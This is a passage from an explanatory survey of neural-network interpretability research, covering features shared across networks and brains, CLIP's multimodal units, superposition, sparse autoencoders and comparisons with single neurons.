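Because the researchers relied on a convolutional network to predict the mouse's neural responses, some of the features they found could have come from the network rather than the mouse. The second day's recordings make this unlikely for the two-part structure, as do the similar images produced with a predictive network of a different design. The test with stripes used only the model's predictions, so the evidence about boundaries is less direct.

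The result only partly confirms a prediction, because nobody had stated in advance how a mouse cell of this kind should behave, and the comparison with InceptionV1 came afterwards. But the study searched for variation of any kind, so it was less likely to find high-low frequency detectors merely because someone hoped to find them.

### One person in photographs, drawings and words

A comparison with human brains involves much more abstract features. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in forming memories, to locate the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name.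 It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman.

Such cells were a small minority. The researchers recorded 993 signals, each from one cell or a few neighbouring ones, and 132 of them responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. Only eight responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to the written name, although three of the 21 sessions included no names. The more recent *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reported a larger share, with 86 of the 314 signals that responded to exactly one picture also responding to the matching name.

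*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. The units were in the part of CLIP that processes images, which receives written words only as images of text. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". A unit for people in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

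The team examined a random sample of 50 units in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model. They judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to respond to several unrelated things and 6% to be uninterpretable so far. With a sample of that size, the true share of interpretable units could be from about 64% to 88%, and the estimate also relies on the researchers' own judgements.

Goh and colleagues tested one unit, for Donald Trump, more closely by labelling about 650 images that produced different levels of activation. More than 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Weaker activations often came from his associates, such as Mike Pence. They therefore compared these units to topics in a language model rather than to the "grandmother neuron" of neuroscience, a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

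There is some evidence that CLIP uses these units. OpenAI describes one that responds both to piggy banks and to an image of the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This mistake would be hard to predict without knowing that the unit also responds to text.

CLIP's neurons resemble the human cells, but only loosely. Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned that they could show each patient only about 90 pictures per session, and that finding pictures that activated a cell so quickly suggests the cell may represent other things too. Some of their cells responded to two people. CLIP was also trained directly to match pictures with words, whereas the patients' cells probably acquired the link through experience of the person.

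Units for particular people recur across CLIP models, but the people differ from model to model. Goh and colleagues found that chance partly determines who gets a unit, and Trump was the only person with one in every CLIP model they examined. Most people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. OpenAI also could not find a unit for San Francisco, although CLIP often recognises photographs taken there, so a combination of units presumably represents the city.

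### Counting shared units in larger models

Since 2025, researchers have measured recurrence in much larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models with up to 30 billion weights and image models with up to 5 billion. They used the same correlation as Li and colleagues, but counted two units as shared only if each was the other's best match among all the units compared. They call these units Rosetta Neurons.

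For models with N units, the number of shared units was close to

c · N^α

where c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 units to 2 million, a factor of 50. If α is 0.6, the number of shared units grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10, so their share of the total falls to roughly a fifth of what it was. Larger models therefore have more units in common, but a growing majority of their units have no such partner.

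This test needs a control because it always finds at least one match. The two units with the highest correlation in the whole comparison are always each other's best match, even if that correlation is low. Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches, with no increase in larger networks, so training must produce most of the shared units.

They also found that as models grow, shared units respond to a narrower range of inputs, while the rest remain less selective. They suggest that the features most useful for reducing a model's error get their own units, and that models mix the less useful ones in ways that differ between networks.

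Gurnee and colleagues had already found a smaller share of "universal neurons" in a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2 than in a small one. But their score subtracts a baseline, the best correlation with randomly rotated units, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this baseline may grow with the model. Suppose a unit's best real match rises from 0.60 to 0.65 in the larger model while the baseline rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.30 even though the match has improved. Dravid and colleagues' count subtracts no baseline and still shows a falling share. But it can also miss shared features, because six face units in one model cannot all pair up with five in another.

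*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Units with close counterparts in the other models appeared early, and over 80% of them still had counterparts at later checkpoints. Ablating these shared units significantly increased the models' prediction error.

Comparing directions instead of units also gives mixed results. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learned one set of concepts jointly from three image models and compared it with sets learned from each model separately. Only 38% of the concepts for one model, and 23% and 26% for the others, had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data also differ.

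### Shared data and shared design

Networks may develop the same features because they learned from the same examples. Many large language models train on Wikipedia and on text from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this explanation by training pairs of small networks and controlling how many examples each pair shared. They measured similarity mainly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in another. In nearly all their experiments, similarity rose with the proportion of shared examples.

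The task also affects how similar two networks become, independently of the data. The researchers made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, and trained pairs of networks on the same images. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In another pair, both networks learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. Networks whose tasks overlapped more were more similar, although the images never changed. Sharing both data and task had the strongest effect.

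A shared design can also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones, and attributes this to their common architecture. The study measured something different from Dravid and colleagues' control, so the two results need not conflict. Two untrained networks can arrange inputs similarly across whole layers without having individual units that correspond. Similarity between layers is therefore poor evidence for shared features unless it is compared with a baseline.

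The same problem affects the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that better models converge on a shared representation of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) adjusted similarity scores to account for the similarity expected by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in larger models then disappeared on measures of the whole layer, including CKA, but models still increasingly agreed on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this is not simply a contrast between global and local structure, because the two kinds of measure also compare different things.

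A feature that recurs in networks with shared training data can still be real, but its recurrence proves less. The Trump unit is a clear example. OpenAI collected CLIP's training data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues thought that data from 2016 would probably have produced a unit for Hillary Clinton as well. High-low frequency detectors depend on something much more general, since texture changes at the edges of objects in almost any collection of photographs. A mouse's visual cortex also isn't trained on ImageNet, so if its cells really do the same job, the common cause is more likely to be how surfaces look than any particular set of training images.

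## Mixed neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network can represent a feature without dedicating a unit to it. In InceptionV1, unit 4e:55 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so no single name fits it. Researchers explain many such polysemantic units by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. To separate the features, they train sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. This method has found curve detectors that were not among InceptionV1's individual units, and millions of features in a commercial language model. Recent tests raise doubts about how many of these features are really in the network and how many are artifacts of the method.

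### Cats, cars and dogs

A unit may look mixed only because nobody has noticed what its inputs have in common. Olah and colleagues ruled this out for 4e:55 with synthesised images, which showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no sign of a shared property. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes 2020 work by Mu and Andreas in which a substantial fraction of units in vision models also responded to seemingly unrelated things, while some responded to related concepts or simple logical combinations of concepts.

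Mixed units make circuits much harder to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which no one can examine separately.

Another circuit in InceptionV1 suggests that a network can mix features even after learning to tell them apart. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car unit.

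Olah and colleagues suggested that sharing units between cars and dogs saves other units for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can work out which of them activated the shared units. They called this superposition. But they inferred its purpose from the weights of one circuit, and did not show that a network can store more features than it has units and then recover them.

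### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A network can store a set of features by adding up the directions of the active ones. It can then read out a feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction and applying a rectifier.

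| Active features | Stored point | Products with d₁, d₂ and d₃ | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first feature is active, the other two products are −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and the rectifier removes it because it is negative. With two active features, the readout still identifies the right ones but halves their values. With all three active, the directions cancel and every output is 0. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

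Both units in this example are mixed. The first has a value of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so someone studying it alone would find no single meaning, even though the layer holds three distinct features.

Real layers have far more dimensions, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller than 0.5. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

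### What the toy models learned

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their inputs were artificial lists of features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list x into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

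Each column of W is one feature's direction, Wᵀ reads the features back out, and b is a list of constants. Training minimised the error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i · (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how rare they were. If they were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. If each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the rectifier never stored more features than it had dimensions, because interference then always adds at least as much error as storing the extra features removes.

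A case with two equally important features and a single hidden number shows why rarity matters. The network can store one feature and always guess the average value of the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. In the second case the rectifier recovers either feature perfectly when the other is zero. If each feature is active with probability p, and the second scheme uses no constants, the average errors are

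One feature stored: p/3 − p²/4

Both stored: p²/3

When features are active 10% of the time, the error is about 0.031 for storing one feature and 0.003 for superposition. When features are always active, storing one is better, with an error of about 0.083 compared with 0.333. The two schemes break even when features are active about 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of abrupt switch in their trained networks and compared it to a phase change such as melting.

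They also varied which features occurred together. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while those that always did tended to get perpendicular ones. This fits the suggestion that InceptionV1 can mix cars with dogs without much confusion because they rarely appear in the same photograph.

These experiments show that superposition can happen in a trained network and explain when it is useful. They don't show that superposition explains unit 4e:55, because the researchers chose the features and made them sparse. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and they suspected that the geometric figures were partly specific to their model.

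Superposition is also not the only possible cause of mixed units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a language model with a single unit that is either on or off. The text has four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the unit switches on only for A, the model is certain of the next word there and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Language models are trained on the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right word, so the average error is

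¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the unit switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the average error is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The error is lower when the unit has two meanings, even though a single unit cannot store overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models in which each unit had one meaning, by letting very few units be active at a time. The units still had mixed meanings, so the researchers decided to look for features in already trained models instead.

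### Why researchers looked for directions

Searching for features in a trained model requires an assumption about their form. Elhage and colleagues assumed that activations can be broken down into features that can be understood independently of one another, and that each feature is a direction. They based this largely on the earlier experiments. They cited the arithmetic with "king" and "queen", noting that it had critics, and the many reports of interpretable units, since a unit is also a direction. They singled out the study of curve detectors as an attempt to answer sceptics with an extremely detailed account of a few units.

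They also argued that a later unit can read a direction in a single step, while a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to read.

The same paper explains why only some units are meaningful. Rectifiers act on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units. Superposition has the opposite effect, because there are more features than units.

The early experiments found directions for some properties, which only partly supports the assumption that everything in a layer is a sum of such directions. The assumption was a reasonable guess given that evidence, and the next method depends on it.

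### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a list of activations x becomes

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a list of constants. An encoder computes each feature's activation much as an ordinary unit would, from a list of weights e_i and a constant c_i:

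f_i(x) = max(0, e_i·x + c_i)

The autoencoder has more features than the layer has units, often many times more. Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to minimise

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖ ]

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds x. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody specifies in advance which properties the features should represent.

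The penalty can favor features that don't line up with single units. Suppose a layer of two units often has the activations (3, 4). With one feature per unit, the features need activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the same point with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If many inputs lie along that direction, having a feature for it lowers the autoencoder's penalty.

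If two unrelated properties often occur together, a sparse autoencoder may also merge them into one direction, because this can give a lower sparsity penalty than two correct directions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several known faults. Autoencoders may also split one concept among several features, or learn a general feature that fails to activate in cases covered by more specific ones.

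### More curve detectors

In 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoder for the part of layer 3b that contains the curve detectors had eight times as many features as that part has units. Some of its features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between those units' preferred orientations.

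Gorton tested the new features with drawn curves of varying orientation and radius, as in the 2020 study, so they are better supported than most autoencoder features. They also show that the layer already carried information about the missing orientations, spread over several units.

The autoencoders also split some mixed units into separate features. Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify one unit in the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder divided its activity among features for gradual changes in brightness at various angles, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor filters. In 3b, the autoencoder split a unit that responds to boundaries, but prefers fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur.

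The most striking case is a unit in 3b that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors, but also produced a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected a fault in the autoencoder and trained two more with a higher penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but the penalty also affects how the autoencoder divides up activity, so the result isn't independent evidence of how the network divides it.

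Gorton called the work a very early report and presented chosen examples without claiming to have tested how typical they are. The new curve detectors can also be interpreted in more than one way. If layer 3b represents orientation as a continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argued in 2026, then ten units and a larger number of autoencoder features are both samples of points on that loop. A larger autoencoder might find more points, with no natural limit on their number.

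### From curves to language models

By then the method had produced its first successes in language models. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 units. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

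Their standards for a good feature came partly from the study of curve detectors. They linked their first requirement, that one can describe when a feature is active, to that study's claims of causality, generality and purity. They also borrowed its practice of weighting each case by activation. But they chose some features that a computer can check without a human labeller, which the curve study could not do with photographs.

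One such feature responds to text in Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training text is in this script, yet it makes up 81% of the places where the feature is active and 98% of those where it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues also measured a correlation of 0.74 between the feature and the presence of the script. The correlation matters because, unlike the 55% figure for the curve detector, it falls when the feature fails to respond to Arabic script. Some of these misses followed a pattern. For example, the feature ignored the Arabic equivalent of "the", which activated a different feature.

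Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the model used the feature. Subtracting it from the layer's activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages that included little Arabic. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91. These results are strong evidence for one feature, but the researchers said they had picked it because it was easy to analyse.

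Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in March 2024. Every layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, and they studied this total halfway through the model. As with word vectors, no single number in the total has a special role, so studying them one by one would make little sense.

Their three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one word or piece of a word, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, which leaves around 12 million that were active at least once.

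One of the main ways Templeton and colleagues studied these features was to look at dataset examples sampled from weak to strong activations, as in the curve study. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist sights. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The units in CLIP that respond to a person in both pictures and words are similar.

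Templeton and colleagues based their approach on superposition and the linear representation hypothesis. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, attribute to Park and colleagues a standard statement of the hypothesis, that networks encode the concepts people understand as weighted combinations of units. The 2013 work started from the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues formalized what it means for a language model to represent such a difference as a direction.

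Chiaburu and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can have all the properties researchers usually optimise (many directions, nearly at right angles, with few active at a time) and still fail to support the hypothesis, because none of those directions has to match a concept a person would recognise.

### Two autoencoders, different features

Researchers can test whether autoencoder features recur across training runs, as they can with units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights.

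They paired up the features of the two autoencoders to maximize their total similarity, once by their directions and once by their encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 features were shared.

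Training more autoencoders helped only slowly. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were still interpretable, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses interpretable features that another would find.

Autoencoders with the activity penalty described above agreed with each other more than a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of the older type, had found over 90% agreement. Agreement rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew, so the very large sets that researchers want for large models are the least reproducible. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a set is a useful way to divide up the activations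 but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, trained on different amounts of text, with a reference trained on 500 million pieces of text. The autoencoder trained on 5 million pieces rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million, 29% did. More data therefore makes features more reproducible, but good reconstruction is almost no evidence that they are.

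Ghosh and colleagues also summarise two replies to Paulo and Belrose. Lan and colleagues found that different sets of features cover similar spaces even when the individual features are not similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur. On this view, the autoencoders learn the same spaces but use different directions within them as features.

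The three directions 120 degrees apart show how this can happen. Any point in the plane is a sum of two of them with positive or zero coefficients. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a new set that describes the plane equally well. But the cosine between each new direction and the nearest old one is 0.5, so under the 0.7 rule no direction in one set matches any in the other.

Such cases should be common if some features, like the circle of months, aren't single directions. Chiaburu and colleagues cite further work, by Engels and colleagues among others, on concepts that take up several dimensions. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different autoencoders may approximate such a feature with different straight lines. The instability would then be stronger evidence against the idea that every feature is one direction than against the existence of the features.

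### Comparisons with random parts

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues asked whether units looked any more meaningful than random directions. In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked much the same question about autoencoder features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

The first experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. The best type recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common, which showed that the task was possible in principle.

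They then trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2 2B while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. They fixed the directions in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, they required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. This is a tight limit, since two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The table shows how close the restricted versions came to normal autoencoders.

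| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, rated automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If the scores barely change when half the autoencoder can't learn, a high score is poor evidence that the learned half has found something in the network. Korznikov and colleagues draw the same conclusion. These results don't mean that the features of normal autoencoders are random. An autoencoder with fixed directions can still learn when to activate each of them, and one with a fixed encoder can learn its directions.

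Autoencoders have also done no better than simple methods at practical tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues that covered 113 tasks, such as telling whether a text has some property. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did not outperform logistic regression, a standard method that learns one weight per input number directly from labelled examples. This matters less for discovering new properties, because logistic regression can only find properties that someone has already labelled.

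### Learned directions in image models

Image models allow a more direct check, because people have already labelled what many photographs contain. Klotz and colleagues matched these labels with the features of autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, allowing several features to represent one concept. They subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger set of features is more likely to produce a match by chance.

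Then they tested the matches with pairs of artificial images that differed in one property. In one pair, a bird's plain belly became striped, so the features matched with "striped belly" should switch on and those matched with "plain belly" should switch off. Like the drawn curves of 2020, these pairs separate the property from whatever usually accompanies it.

Larger sets of features matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edits, so part of the better match must come from features that correlate with a concept without tracking it. Klotz and colleagues recommend sets of moderate size. This recommendation fits poorly with the view that a layer holds an enormous number of features and that a large enough autoencoder will find them all.

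Chiaburu and colleagues tried to automate the human part of the test. They gave a language model written captions for parts of five images, along with a feature's activation in each part, and asked it what the feature detects. A language model then used this description to predict the feature's activation in other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This score did not correlate with the usual measures of autoencoder quality, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A claim that one method gives more interpretable features than another may therefore depend on which measure is used.

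Neither result settles whether learned directions beat single units in image models. Gorton's selected examples are the most direct evidence on that question.

### A second look at single units

Researchers have recently made that comparison in more depth in language models, and units have done better than expected. A transformer layer computes the activations of its units and then mixes them with another set of weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the mixed output, where single numbers have no special role. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

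Their main test was grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the strength of the preference for the right verb. To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = [ m(C) − m(none) ] / [ m(whole model) − m(none) ]

where "none" means that every unit has its average value. If the whole model's preference is 6, the circuit's is 5.4 and the baseline is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. With an improved way of choosing which units to include, a circuit of about 200 units in Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfectly faithful, and removing those units destroyed the preference. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

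Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and a unit that matters for it can do several other things elsewhere. The result shows that a small set of units controls the behaviour, but not that each unit has one meaning. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on this result by searching for groups of units that support recurring behaviours.

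Shabalin and Piotrowski compared units with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many learned features were near copies of single units, with almost the same input and output directions. These copies were a minority of each transcoder's features but accounted for more than half of all feature activity in late layers. They were much less common in early layers.

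The copies were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the copies correspond stably to something in the network, but in their largest transcoders, about half of the features that recurred in a second training run were not copies of single units. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were copies (78%). In those with a million features, 10,500 of 22,000 were copies (48%).

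In an automatic test, units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only on their strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret across the whole range of activations. The transcoder features that copied units typically activated only about a third as often as the original units. A transcoder feature may therefore be a unit without its weaker, more mixed responses.

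Learned features still have a clear advantage over units for very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase, while the share for units was close to zero. In Gemma 4 26B, which has many more units, the share for units was 20.1%, as expected if units become mixed when a model has too few of them.
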